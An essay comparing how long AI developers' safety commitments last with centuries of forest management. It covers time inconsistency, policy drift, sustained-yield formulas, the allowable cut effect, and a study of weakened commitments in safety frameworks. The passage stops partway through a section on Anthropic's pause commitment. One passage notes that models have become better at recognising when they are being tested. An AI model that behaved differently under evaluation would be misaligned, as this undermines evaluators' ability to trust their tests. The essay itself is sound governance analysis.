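# Keeping AI safety commitments over decades: evidence from long-term forest management

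## What does a long commitment have to survive?

Forest management is the work of deciding when to plant, thin and fell the trees on a piece of land. A rotation is the number of years between planting a stand of trees and felling it. *The advantages of extending crop rotations*, in the Irish Farmers Journal, reports that fast-growing Sitka spruce reaches its best average yield at about 46 years, and oak and beech at 80 to 96. The European Environment Agency gives 80 to 100 years as the common felling age of Scots pine and Norway spruce in Europe, and 110 to 150 as that of oak. Someone who plants trees at 25 may therefore live to sell Sitka spruce, but almost certainly not oak.

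A forest plan is useful only if people who had no part in writing it keep following it, under prices and governments that its writers could not foresee. The same is true of AI safety commitments, which are published statements by AI developers or public bodies that they will do, or refrain from doing, something to limit harm from AI. The detailed ones date from 2023 at the earliest, which is too recent to show much about what lasts. Forestry has a far longer record, including both plans that people kept and plans that they dropped. The comparison is weakened by the difference in pace, since an oak wood changes slowly and an AI developer can go through more upheaval in three years than a forest estate does in thirty. But commitments probably weaken with the number of upheavals rather than the number of years, so the two cases are more comparable than they look.

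### What developers and governments have promised

The most detailed safety commitments are frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out how it tests its most capable models for danger and what it will do if they cross a stated threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a developer usually picks the risks it will watch for (most choose chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously), decides what level of capability would be dangerous, and names the safeguards it will apply at that level. The result is a set of if-then promises. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten its security, restrict access to the model and monitor its use in real time. Some frameworks also contain a pause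 commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. In the second version of its framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model that reached its "Critical" level until specified safeguards were in place.

Sixteen developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Governments have started to write some of this into law. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets transparency and safety requirements for general-purpose models, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to be transparent about their safety frameworks and to report incidents. But most of what the frameworks contain is still voluntary, and a developer can rewrite its own. Several did so in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, adding sections on risks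 such as harmful manipulation and models that replicate themselves.

### Four threats

Staff turnover is the most ordinary threat. The people who knew why a rule was there leave, and their replacements have only the text. If a forester works for forty years, an oak stand felled at 150 years old needs at least four foresters in succession, and each new one has to learn from the last which trees to leave alone. AI developers have the same problem over a shorter period. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into numbered safety levels but left level four and above to be defined later. The people who write those definitions decide how much Anthropic must do to keep its commitment, and they may not include anyone who made it.

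A change of leader or owner is more dangerous, because the newcomer has the authority to drop the rule and may have arrived intending to. A family might let its oaks stand for a century and then sell the estate to a buyer who has borrowed the purchase price. Felling the mature trees would be the quickest way to repay the loan, and the family's intentions do not bind the buyer unless someone wrote them into the deed. The chipmaker NVIDIA has a framework that scores models from one to five for risk, and a model that scores four needs a detailed risk assessment and the approval of the head of the business unit. A new head may give that approval much more easily, even if the rule stays the same.

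Commercial pressure can weaken a commitment even when the same people stay in charge. Timber owners west of the Cascades in the American Pacific Northwest used to fell Douglas-fir at its "biological" rotation of perhaps 80 to 100 years, the age that gives the most wood per year over the long run. Most companies now fell at a "financial" rotation that is often less than half as long, according to the Sightline Institute (2022). Once a stand gains value more slowly than other investments would, the owner earns more by cutting it and investing the proceeds. A developer with a finished model and unfinished safeguards is in a similar position, since every week of waiting loses sales. Bengio and colleagues note the argument that developers' incentives do not fit well with thorough risk assessment.

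A change in the world can also make a commitment obsolete. Mediterranean growers have kept groves of cork oak for centuries, stripping the bark for bottle stoppers and leaving the trees standing. The Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking, points out that the largest threat to those groves in recent decades has been the aluminium screw cap and the plastic cork. Without the wine trade, there is little money in looking after the trees. In AI, the tests tend to go out of date. The developer xAI tied its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks, which are standardised tests of what a model can do. When many models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, and models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested. A developer can then keep its promise to the letter and learn little about whether the model is dangerous.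 Of the four threats, this is the only one where dropping the commitment may be the right decision.

### Promises that are best to make and not to keep

A commitment can fail even if the same people stay in charge, want the same things and understand their situation perfectly. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* as time inconsistency, where a promise that is best to make today is no longer best to keep when the time comes.

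"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where it would be better for everyone if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will not pay for dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once houses are standing, the best thing the government can do is protect them. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams after all. Patents raise the same problem. The prospect of a patent makes people invent, but once the invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it.

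The mathematics is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in two periods, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions in those periods, and S the welfare that results. The public's first decision depends on the policy it expects later, so x₁ is a function X₁(π₁, π₂); its second is a function X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as settled, and picks the π₂ at which

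∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government choosing the whole plan at the start would add one more term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The later government leaves out the effect of its policy on people's earlier decisions, multiplied by the effect of those decisions on welfare. The policy planned in advance and the one chosen later therefore agree only if people do not act on what they expect, or if their acting on it makes no difference to welfare. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even when the later government is far-sighted, because it has no reason to count an influence on decisions already made. Their remedy is a rule that takes the later choice away, such as a law against building on the flood plain.

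Suppose a government wants landowners to plant oak, so it promises that they will be free to fell it. A century later, the public loves the wood, and the popular course is to forbid felling. Landowners who see this coming plant something that grows faster, or nothing. A pause commitment has much the same problem. When a developer makes it, the threshold is far away and the promise earns the trust of regulators, customers and recruits. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the developer already has that trust and has more to lose by pausing. The parallel is weaker where a developer expects to need the same trust again, because breaking the promise would then harm the developer too. How much harm it would do in practice is an empirical question.

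### Change without repeal

Time inconsistency explains why people want to get out of a commitment, but they do not always have to repeal it to do so. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, the political scientist Hacker (2004) examined American social programmes, which scholars agreed had survived decades of attack almost intact. The programmes had changed little on paper, but they protected people against a shrinking share of the risks they faced because work and family life had changed. Hacker called this drift, meaning a change in a policy's effects "without significant changes" in its structure.

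Hacker's main point is that drift is often a deliberate strategy, though it can be an accident. In 1974 Congress passed a law on workplace benefits with a little-noticed clause that exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and from then on they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they managed fairly easily.

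Hacker also argues that how a policy changes depends on how hard it is to repeal and how hard it is to turn to new purposes. If both are easy, opponents will revise or abolish the policy openly. If it is hard to repeal but loosely worded, the officials who run it can use it for new purposes, which Hacker, following Kathleen Thelen, calls conversion. Where opponents can pass new laws but cannot remove the old one, they add a rival scheme on top of it. Drift is most likely when a policy is hard both to repeal and to repurpose. On Hacker's account, then, making a commitment hard to repeal may only mean that it is undermined less visibly.

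Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, give plainer examples, such as a minimum wage that loses value because it isn't indexed to inflation, or an agency whose inspectors can no longer keep up with the number of sites. They reserve "drift" for cases where the rule and its interpretation both stay fixed, but concede that drift and conversion often overlap. For forests and AI frameworks, it is more useful to define drift broadly, as any case where changes in definitions, budgets or circumstances alter what a rule does but not its wording. A felling limit restrains less logging when the ten inspectors who enforced it in one district have to cover five. Bengio and colleagues describe how some AI developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds to the risk from existing models. As the models on the market become more dangerous, that rule allows developers to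 release more dangerous models without any change to its wording.

Drift is easy to miss, even for scholars. Hacker developed the idea further in a chapter of *Beyond Continuity* (2005). In their introduction to the book, the editors, Streeck and Thelen, complain that scholars tend to understate gradual change or treat it as minor adjustment within a stable system. A count of repeals will therefore make commitments look stronger than they are.

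### An illustrative sum

Small risks add up over a long period. If each change of leadership carries a 10% chance that the new leader repeals the commitment, the chance that it survives twenty changes is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With a 2% risk at each change, the chance of survival rises to about 67%. If a new leader takes over every five years, twenty changes take a century, which is less than the usual life of an oak crop. For a commitment to have at least even odds of lasting the century, the risk at each change has to be about 3.4% or lower.

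These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats repeal as permanent and possible only when leaders change. It also ignores drift. Its most important assumption is that the chances are independent, which is unlikely because one leader's actions can affect the next leader's. Hacker argues that policies last longer when organised groups benefit from them and people build their plans around them, so each leader who keeps a rule may make it harder for the next to drop it. A leader who suspends a rule once, in an emergency, can also make it easier to drop by setting a precedent for every successor.

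Commitments also differ in their risk of repeal. If half of them face a 2% chance of repeal at each change and half face an 18% chance, the average is still 10%, but about 34% survive twenty changes, compared with 12% if all faced the average risk. After ten changes, about 86% of the survivors are commitments with the 2% risk. Anyone who studied only those survivors would estimate the risk of repeal at about 4%, less than half the original group's average.

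### The trouble with old forests

The forest record is full of survivorship bias. A wood that has stood for four hundred years attracts visitors and historians, but one that its owner felled and ploughed in 1700 has mostly left no trace, and neither has the plan that was supposed to protect it. The AI record may be biased the other way, since the news covers broken promises but rarely kept ones. Comparing the number of successes in the two records would therefore make foresters look better at keeping commitments than they are.

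The best-known story about forestry and foresight is set at New College, Oxford, which dates from 1379 and has a dining hall with great oak beams. In the legend, someone finds beetles in the beams, and the fellows despair of finding oaks large enough to replace them. They send for the college forester, who has been expecting them. The founders had planted a grove to provide the new beams, and for five hundred years each forester had told the next not to cut it. David Cameron told a version of the story as British prime minister, in a party conference speech on long-term planning.

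The college's archivist tells the tale differently, in an account preserved in Muffett's *The beams in the roof of New College, Oxford*. In 1859 the students told the fellows that the hall roof needed repair. In 1862 the senior fellow, on a tour of the college's estates, had the largest oaks in its woods at Akeley and Great Horwood in Buckinghamshire felled for the new beams. The college had acquired the woods in 1441, decades after it built the hall, and nobody had set the oaks aside for the roof. Cherwell's *Cameron in Tory conference Oxford analogy blunder* quotes the archivist, Jennifer Thorp, calling the tale a "myth" in 2008.

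The legend still has defenders. Rose (2008), in *The oak beams*, wrote for the Long Now Foundation that Stewart Brand, who popularised the story, had "chased it all down and verified it", but Rose did not give the evidence. The foundation's later retelling acknowledges that the story is probably a blend of myth and reality. The college had already renewed the hall roof in 1786, a date that British History Online's *New College* confirms. According to Atlas Obscura's *Oak Beams, New College Oxford*, the builders used pitch pine, apparently because they could not get large oak. This counts heavily against the story, because if foresters had been keeping a grove for the hall, the builders should have been able to use its oaks.

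The college's woodsmen followed a routine. They grew oak among hazel and ash, cut the hazel and ash for poles every 20 to 25 years, and left the oaks to grow for 150 years or more until someone needed large timber. Nobody had to remember a promise about a roof, and each generation could sell the poles while the oaks grew.

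## How does a sustained-yield plan bind the people who cut the trees?

The woodsmen of New College could leave their oaks standing until someone needed large timber, but the silver mines of Saxony, in eastern Germany, needed wood all the time. Around 1700 the mines employed about 10,000 miners, and their smelting furnaces burned enormous quantities of charcoal and firewood, according to *Three hundred years of applied sustainability in forestry* (Schmithüsen, 2013). Generations of felling had left large areas bare, and grazing cattle, pigs and goats kept the trees from growing back.

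Hans Carl von Carlowitz was the official who had to find the wood. He had worked in the Saxon mining administration since the 1670s, though not as a forester, and became its head in September 1712, according to *Hans Carl von Carlowitz Sylvicultura Oeconomica* (Bendix, 2014). He finished his book *Sylvicultura oeconomica* the next month, and it came out in 1713. In it he blamed the shortage on people who stripped forests for quick profits, and warned that wood would run out unless someone systematically replanted the cleared land. He also suggested insulating houses and building furnaces that burned less fuel. He called for a "continuing, stable and sustained use" of wood, and his word for "sustained", *nachhaltend* or *nachhaltig*, is the root of the modern German word for sustainability.

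In 1560 Saxony ordered people to cut only as much wood as the forests could go on supplying, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *First recorded notion of sustainable forestry*. Saxony ran short of wood anyway. An order like that is hard to enforce, because nobody can tell whether a particular felling breaks it without knowing how much wood the forest holds and how fast it grows. The German forester Georg Ludwig Hartig made this point in 1795, when he wrote that nobody could expect sustained forestry unless someone calculated how much wood to take. His test was that later generations should get at least as much from the forest as the living do. Foresters came to use the term sustained yield for cutting a forest no faster than it can supply wood indefinitely.

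### The normal forest

The simplest way to calculate the annual cut is to divide the forest's area by the number of years in the rotation. An owner with 10,000 acres and a 60-year rotation can fell about 167 acres every year, and by the time the last plot is cut, the first is ready again. Recknagel's *The Theory and Practice of Working Plans* (1917), a textbook that brought European methods to American foresters, gives this example and then adjusts it for differences in land quality. At 60 years, white pine yields 60,200 board feet an acre on the best land but only 33,600 on the worst. A forester who wants the same amount of wood every year therefore has to count 1.79 acres of the worst land as one acre of the best.

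German foresters turned the scheme into an ideal that they called the normal forest. It has an equal area of trees of every age up to the rotation, each growing as well as the site allows. Suppose that a forest covers 1,000 hectares, has a rotation of 80 years and adds 5 m³ of wood per hectare each year. Each one-year age class then covers 12.5 hectares. The oldest trees stand at 400 m³ per hectare, so the oldest class holds 5,000 m³, which is exactly what the whole forest grows in a year. The forester fells that class, replants it, and finds another class of the same size ready the next year. The average hectare holds half as much wood as the oldest, so the forest as a whole holds 200,000 m³. In general,

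normal stock = rotation × yearly growth / 2.

The formula is approximate, because trees do not grow at a steady pace. For white pine near Ithaca, New York, Recknagel replaces the one-half with a factor that rises from about 0.31 for a 30-year rotation to 0.54 for a 140-year one. A forest can also have the right volume and still be far from normal. If every tree in the example were 40 years old, the forest would hold the same 200,000 m³, but the forester would have nothing ripe to fell for another 40 years.

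Recknagel doubts that a normal forest has ever existed, and uses it as a standard for judging what a real forest lacks. Many foresters still tried to create one, often by planting even-aged stands of a single species, and these stands did ecological harm.

### The Austrian formula

In 1788 the imperial treasury in Vienna issued a decree with a rule for bringing a real forest closer to the normal one. The rule sets the allowable cut, the volume of wood that a plan permits people to fell in a year:

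allowable cut = growth + (actual stock − normal stock) / adjustment period.

Suppose the forest in the example has been overcut and holds only 180,000 m³, though it still grows 5,000 m³ a year. If the forester wants to make up the shortfall in 20 years, the allowable cut is 5,000 + (180,000 − 200,000)/20, or 4,000 m³. The forest then gains 1,000 m³ a year. After 20 years it reaches its normal stock, and the allowable cut rises to 5,000 m³. If a forest has too much old timber, the allowable cut is larger than its growth until the surplus is gone.

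The original rule spread the adjustment over the whole rotation, which would give a cut of 4,750 m³ here. Later foresters, including Karl in 1838 and Carl Heyer in 1841, chose the period to suit the forest and its owner. In Recknagel's example of a pine forest with over a million board feet more than its normal stock, the allowable cut is 29,750 board feet a year if the forester spreads the surplus over the 200-year rotation, and 45,500 if the forester spreads it over 50 years. Karl's formula, which measures growth differently, gives 56,700 for the same forest.

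The formula therefore leaves plenty of room for judgement. Someone has to choose the rotation, the adjustment period and the method of measuring growth, and even the factor of one-half affects the result. If the forest in the example were white pine, Recknagel's factor for an 80-year rotation would be 0.475. The normal stock would fall to 190,000 m³ and the allowable cut would rise from 4,000 to 4,500. But the forester has to write these choices down, so a later forester can see and challenge them.

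Recknagel's main objection is that the formula treats growth and normal stock as fixed, when storms, fellings and replanting keep changing them. A cut calculated once would soon no longer suit the forest, so Recknagel wants it recalculated at least every ten years and considers fixing it for a whole rotation "little better than a useless play". German foresters had learned this from experience. Hartig, who took charge of the Prussian forests in 1811, drew up plans that shared out the expected wood over the entire rotation. His contemporary Heinrich Cotta, in Saxony, came to plan fellings and plantings only for the next decade, and later practice moved towards Cotta's approach. The plans that lasted were those that foresters expected to revise while keeping the same aim.

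Revising the plan also carries a risk, because each revision can restart the adjustment period. After ten years of cutting 4,000 m³ a year, the forest in the example would hold 190,000 m³, with ten years of the adjustment period left. A new forester who started a fresh 20-year period would get an allowable cut of 4,500 m³ a year. If every successor did the same, they would all be following the formula, but the shortfall would only halve each decade and never quite close.

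### What a successor inherits

A forester who takes over a sustained-yield plan inherits a map that divides the forest into compartments and shows where each age class stands, an inventory of the volume of wood, and a figure for the allowable cut. The forester does not need to have met the people who wrote the plan, or to trust them, because anyone with the training can go into the woods and check it.

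Growth is the hardest of these figures to observe, but foresters can estimate it with simple tools. Recknagel describes a forester boring into a spruce 28 inches across and counting eight rings in the outermost inch. For a tree of average height growth, the forester divides 450 by the number of rings times the diameter, to get growth of about 2% a year. If the tree is typical of a stand with 2,400 board feet an acre, the stand is adding about 48 board feet an acre each year. A second forester can check the estimate by boring another tree.

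The next inventory also reveals overcutting. If a forester in the example fells 6,000 m³ a year for a decade instead of the permitted 4,000, and growth stays the same, the stock falls to 170,000 m³. The formula then allows only 3,500 m³ a year. The next forester can work out roughly how much extra the last one took and how long it will take to make up.

None of this physically stops anyone from felling too much. The Austrian formula is the kind of binding rule that Kydland and Prescott recommended only if someone with authority acts when the figures don't match. The German states tried to provide for this by dividing the work. By the early twentieth century, special commissioners usually drew up the long-term plans, and the foresters who ran each district needed approval from above for each year's fellings, so the person under pressure to sell wood did not decide alone how much to sell.

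### What waiting costs

A sustained-yield plan keeps a lot of the owner's money tied up in standing trees. The normal forest in the example holds 200,000 m³ of wood and supplies 5,000 m³ a year, a return of 2.5%. If the owner could sell all the wood and invest the proceeds at 5%, the interest would be worth 10,000 m³ a year. A real sale would bring in less, because young trees are worth little. But the trees over 40 years old hold three quarters of the volume, and the interest from selling those alone would be worth 7,500 m³ a year.

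The German forester Martin Faustmann published the standard way of doing such sums in 1849. He wanted to know what bare forest land was worth if its owner planted it, felled the trees at a given age, replanted, and carried on forever. Helmedag (2018), in *From 1849 back to 1788*, writes the answer as

V = (f(T) × e^(−iT) − L) / (1 − e^(−iT)).

Here V is the value of a hectare of bare land, T is the rotation in years, f(T) is the money from felling the trees at age T after logging costs, L is the cost of planting and i is the rate of interest. The discount factor e^(−iT) is the value today of one unit of money received after T years. The numerator is therefore the profit on a single rotation in today's money. Dividing by the denominator adds the profits of all later rotations, each discounted by a further T years.

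With interest compounded once a year at rate i, the discount factor over T years is 1/(1 + i)^T. An oak crop that will bring in 10,000 after 100 years is worth about 520 today at 3% and 76 at 5%. At 5%, an owner who spends more than 76 on planting it loses money, unless it brings in income before the harvest. The next crop, in 200 years, adds only about 0.58 to today's value, so a promise to supply wood forever is worth hardly more than a promise of one harvest.

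Others had reached much the same result earlier. *The emergence and early development of forest resource economic thought* (Viitala, 2016) traces the essence of the formula to John Richards, an English land surveyor, in 1730. Faustmann took the rotation as given, but later economists looked for the rotation that makes the land worth most. They concluded that owners should fell the trees once another year's growth is worth no more than a year's interest on the timber and the land. A higher interest rate therefore means earlier felling. Most owners of Douglas-fir in the Pacific Northwest now use a "financial" rotation based on this logic.

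### Land rent or forest income?

German foresters argued about this for much of the nineteenth century. One school wanted to maximise land rent, the return on the land after charging interest on all the capital invested in it, including the standing trees. The other wanted to maximise forest income, the yearly surplus from the whole forest, and charged no interest on the standing trees. In the symbols above, the second school chose the rotation that maximises (f(T) − L)/T.

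Möhring (2001), in *The German struggle between the 'Bodenreinertragslehre' (land rent theory) and 'Waldreinertragslehre'*, explains that the land-rent school's advice meant shorter rotations and fewer standing trees, which conflicted with sustained yield. The forest-income approach seemed to suit Germany better, since foresters there managed existing forests rather than investing in bare land. But it implied an interest rate of zero, as if wood in a hundred years were worth as much as wood today. Möhring thinks neither theory helped German foresters much with real decisions.

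Economists still disagree about who was right. Helmedag sides with the forest-income school, using an example with an invented, very fast-growing crop and an interest rate of 10%. Faustmann's approach gives a rotation of 10.7 years and a yearly income of 165.9 per hectare, while the best rotation for forest income is 11.3 years and brings in 169.1. Helmedag concludes that an owner who already has trees of every age loses money each year by using the shorter rotation. Viitala argues that Faustmann's formula applies to a normal forest too, and calls it an illusion that having trees of every age removes the wait.

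Viitala seems right about owners who are free to sell. Moving to a shorter rotation means felling some stands early, and Helmedag's comparison of yearly incomes leaves out the money from those fellings. If a law or a deed forbids running down the stock, the owner cannot get that money, and the forest-income rule makes more sense. The two schools therefore disagreed partly about whether to take the commitment to sustained yield as given or to ask whether it was worth its cost.

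In practice, the longer rotations mostly survived. Helmedag notes that foresters fell trees much later than Faustmann recommends, and that writers on forestry have long suggested a low interest rate of about 3%. Most German states still used their older planning methods in the early twentieth century, partly out of habit. Saxony was the exception and began to account for land rent in the 1860s.

The Austrian formula contains no interest rate, but financial pressure can still affect the allowable cut through the choice of rotation. Suppose a new owner of the overcut forest shortens its rotation from 80 to 60 years while growth stays at 5,000 m³ a year. The normal stock drops to 150,000 m³, so the forest's shortfall of 20,000 m³ becomes a surplus of 30,000 m³, and the allowable cut rises from 4,000 to 6,500 m³ a year. This is a case of drift because the allowable cut rises even though the formula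 and the trees are unchanged.

### Felling trees against future growth

The growth figure is an even weaker point, because it can be based on a forecast. Luckert (1996), in *Welfare Implications of the Allowable Cut Effect*, traces the term "allowable cut effect" to Schweitzer and colleagues, who defined it in 1972 as an immediate increase in the allowable cut that comes from expecting larger future yields.

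Suppose the forester in the example plans to use fertiliser and better seedlings, and expects growth to rise from 5,000 to 6,000 m³ a year. With the normal stock still at 200,000 m³, the allowable cut rises from 4,000 to 5,000 m³. The extra felling starts at once, before any tree has grown faster. If the treatment fails and growth stays at 5,000 m³, the loggers cut everything the forest adds. Twenty years later the stock is still 180,000 m³, with none of the planned recovery.

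A faster-growing forest should also hold more wood. With growth of 6,000 m³, the normal stock would be 240,000 m³, and the allowable cut over a 20-year adjustment would fall to 3,000 m³. The forester gets the larger cut by updating the growth figure and leaving the normal stock unchanged. But if the adjustment runs over the 80-year rotation, as in the original Austrian rule, updating both figures still raises the cut, from 4,750 to 5,250 m³.

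Recknagel guards against this by insisting on growth "as it actually is", which foresters can measure. Heyer's 1841 version was looser because it let foresters allow for probable changes in growth during the adjustment period. That made the plan more realistic if the forecasts were good, but foresters could also use an optimistic forecast to justify more felling.

The effect became an issue in the United States, where public agencies managed forests with a lot of old timber. American foresters had adopted sustained yield from Europe because they feared a "timber famine", which never came, according to the US Forest Service's *The Economic Legacy of Early Foresters*. By the 1970s some agencies were using even-flow rules, under which they tried to sell about the same volume of timber in every period. They had to make the old timber last until the young trees were ready to fell, so they could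 sell it faster if they expected the young trees to grow faster.

A simplified version of Luckert's model shows how this works. Suppose a forest has 120,000 m³ of old trees that have stopped growing, and young trees that will hold 80,000 m³ by the second of two periods. An even flow is 100,000 m³ per period. If the agency invests in the young trees and expects them to reach 100,000 m³, the even flow rises to 110,000 m³. The extra 10,000 m³ cut in the first period all comes from old trees, which the investment did not affect. If the young trees then reach only 80,000 m³, the second period has 90,000 m³ left to fell, 10,000 m³ less than it would have had without the forecast.

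These forecasts strongly influenced real plans. *Sensitivity of allowable cuts to intensive management* (Fight and Schweitzer, 1974) tested the calculations for two areas of federal land. The allowable cut depended mainly on the assumed long-term growth, on how long extra growth had to build up before anyone could fell it, and on the amount and ages of the existing trees, which foresters could measure.

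Economists argued mostly about whether the effect wasted money. Critics complained that it credited investments in young trees with income from cutting old ones. An agency could make a poor investment look good by choosing a district with plenty of old timber, even if its soil was bad for growing more. The calculation also treated a cubic metre of old-growth timber as equal to a cubic metre of whatever replaced it, though the two may sell for very different prices. Defenders, including the economist Clark Binkley, replied that if society wants an even flow of wood, the effect is a legitimate part of the return on planting. Luckert answers that this assumes the policy the critics were questioning.

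The defenders are right that people are more willing to plant trees if they see some benefit within their own careers. But the same arrangement rewards optimism, because foresters who forecast more growth can sell more wood straight away, and decades may pass before anyone can tell whether they were right. If they were wrong, their successors have less to fell. Revising the plan after ten years helps only if the expected growth would show in the trees by then.

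A safety plan for AI could have the same fault, though this is an inference from forestry. A developer might release a more capable model now because it expects its researchers to find a better way to monitor it within a year. The release goes ahead whether or not the research succeeds, and the people who made the forecast may have left by the time anyone finds out. To avoid this, a developer could follow Recknagel's rule for growth and count only the safeguards it has already tested.

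## What has happened to AI developers' safety promises so far?

A forester who doubts a sustained-yield plan can bore into a tree and count the rings, but outsiders have no such test for an AI developer's safety commitments. They have to compare what the developer told the public it was promising, the text it published, and what it then did, which often differ. Anthropic, for example, has described a promise in the same words while loosening the published text, and has also done more than its text required.

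### Comparing the versions

The text is the easiest of the three to study, because developers publish it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, from Anthropic's first in September 2023 to July 2026. Seven of the twelve developers had revised theirs at least once. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, covering 710 commitments. Earlier researchers had mostly judged frameworks at a single point in time. Stelling and colleagues, for example, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria in 2025, but tracked changes for only two developers.

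Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a developer takes on a practice, whether it says it "must" or only "may" do it. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for a passage on the same subject in the newer one, then classed the commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, or relocated to another document or a non-binding section. Commitments that appeared only in the newer version counted as additions.

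A change was material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds them, what they will disclose, or what happens after a given test result. Replacing "will" with "may" was material, and so was dropping an item from a list that began with "including". Dropping an item from a list that began with "for example" was not, because the rule the list illustrated was unchanged.

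Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The 230 include 54 changes that made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another, which count as weakening under Zhu's rules. Excluding them from the analysis lowers the share to 70%.

Developers also made 173 new commitments. If these count as changes too, 230 of 479 changes, or 48%, went towards weaker commitments. The frameworks therefore did not simply shrink, and developers made new promises nearly as often as they loosened old ones. But a new promise makes up for an old one only if it guards against the same danger, and a third of the additions come from one revision by Meta. Adding up Zhu's figures for each developer gives:

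| Developer | Revisions compared | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Changes not fully identified by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 | no account published |

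The last column concerns silent revision, meaning a change to a published commitment that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify. Zhu asked whether someone who read only the changelog or announcement would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. Often they would learn that it had changed but not in which direction. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of how to improve its framework every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve. Its changelog has an entry about "adjusting the update cadence", but readers cannot tell from it that the discussions may become less frequent.

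Six developers published accounts of their revisions. Those revisions contained 392 material changes, and the accounts did not mention 30% of them at all. The share rises to 64% if partly disclosed changes, like Microsoft's, are also counted as undisclosed.

On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count the figures were 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. So developers were only slightly more likely to leave out a weakening altogether, but they were more likely to mention its subject without saying whether the commitment had become weaker or stronger. Zhu does not conclude that they meant to mislead, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe new measures they have worked on.

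### How far to trust the count

Anthropic's Claude models helped code the changes in the first pass and did all the reliability checks, so Anthropic's products helped grade Anthropic and its rivals. Zhu settled the disputed cases and was the only person who coded the changes. Zhu had also written the coding rules and proposed the hypothesis.

The coders agreed closely on which changes were material and whether they strengthened or weakened a commitment, but much less on whether the developer had disclosed them. On a sample of changes, two other Claude models agreed with Zhu's final decisions at 0.59 and 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, the lenient figure for silent changes fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding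 that most changes to existing commitments weakened them is therefore more reliable than the findings about disclosure, and the 30% figure is the least reliable.

A count also gives the same weight to dropping a promise to stop training a dangerous model as to holding a meeting once a year instead of twice. Without similar figures for other industries, nobody can say whether 64% is unusual. Looking at the wording helps in judging how much the changes matter.

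### Four changes of wording

In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The second version, from April 2025, drops this promise and keeps only a clause that lets OpenAI decide whether to use outside evaluators. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this, though one lists a more controversial change that allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection.

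Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model would cross it if it "can or has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster, "e.g. 2x", than in 2020–2024. In September 2025 DeepMind removed the figure and the dates, so the comparison is now with "historical rates". It also deleted "can", so a model now crosses the threshold only if it has already produced the speed-up. DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Without a number, nobody outside the company can tell when DeepMind has passed the threshold, just as nobody could check a forest's allowable cut if it had no volume. DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, instead strengthened more commitments (ten) than it weakened (six).

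Meta's framework used to give "Do not release" as the consequence of a high-risk result. In April 2026 Meta changed this to "Deploy with mitigations" and said so plainly in its changelog. The practical difference may be smaller than it looks, because Meta was already meant to reduce the risk to moderate under the old text, and under the new one it needs strong evidence that its safeguards can withstand attack before it deploys such a model. Meta was less open in March 2025, when it replaced the file of its first framework with a different text under the same version number. The replacement no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones.

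xAI's December 2025 framework allowed a model to be deployed only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. This was a low bar, but anyone who ran the test could check whether a model met it. In June 2026 xAI replaced this limit with a general statement that it applies "a systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk. xAI has never published an account of any of its revisions to the framework.

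Both DeepMind and xAI dropped a number that outsiders could have held them to. They may have had good reasons, since benchmarks go out of date and a threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing. But future leaders at either company now have more discretion to decide that a model is acceptable.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic has revised its safety policy more often than any other developer, and its documents are detailed enough for a reader to follow one promise from beginning to end. The safety levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy, called ASLs, were loosely based on those laboratories use for dangerous germs. When the first version came out, Anthropic's models were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

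In that version, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could meet their safety requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

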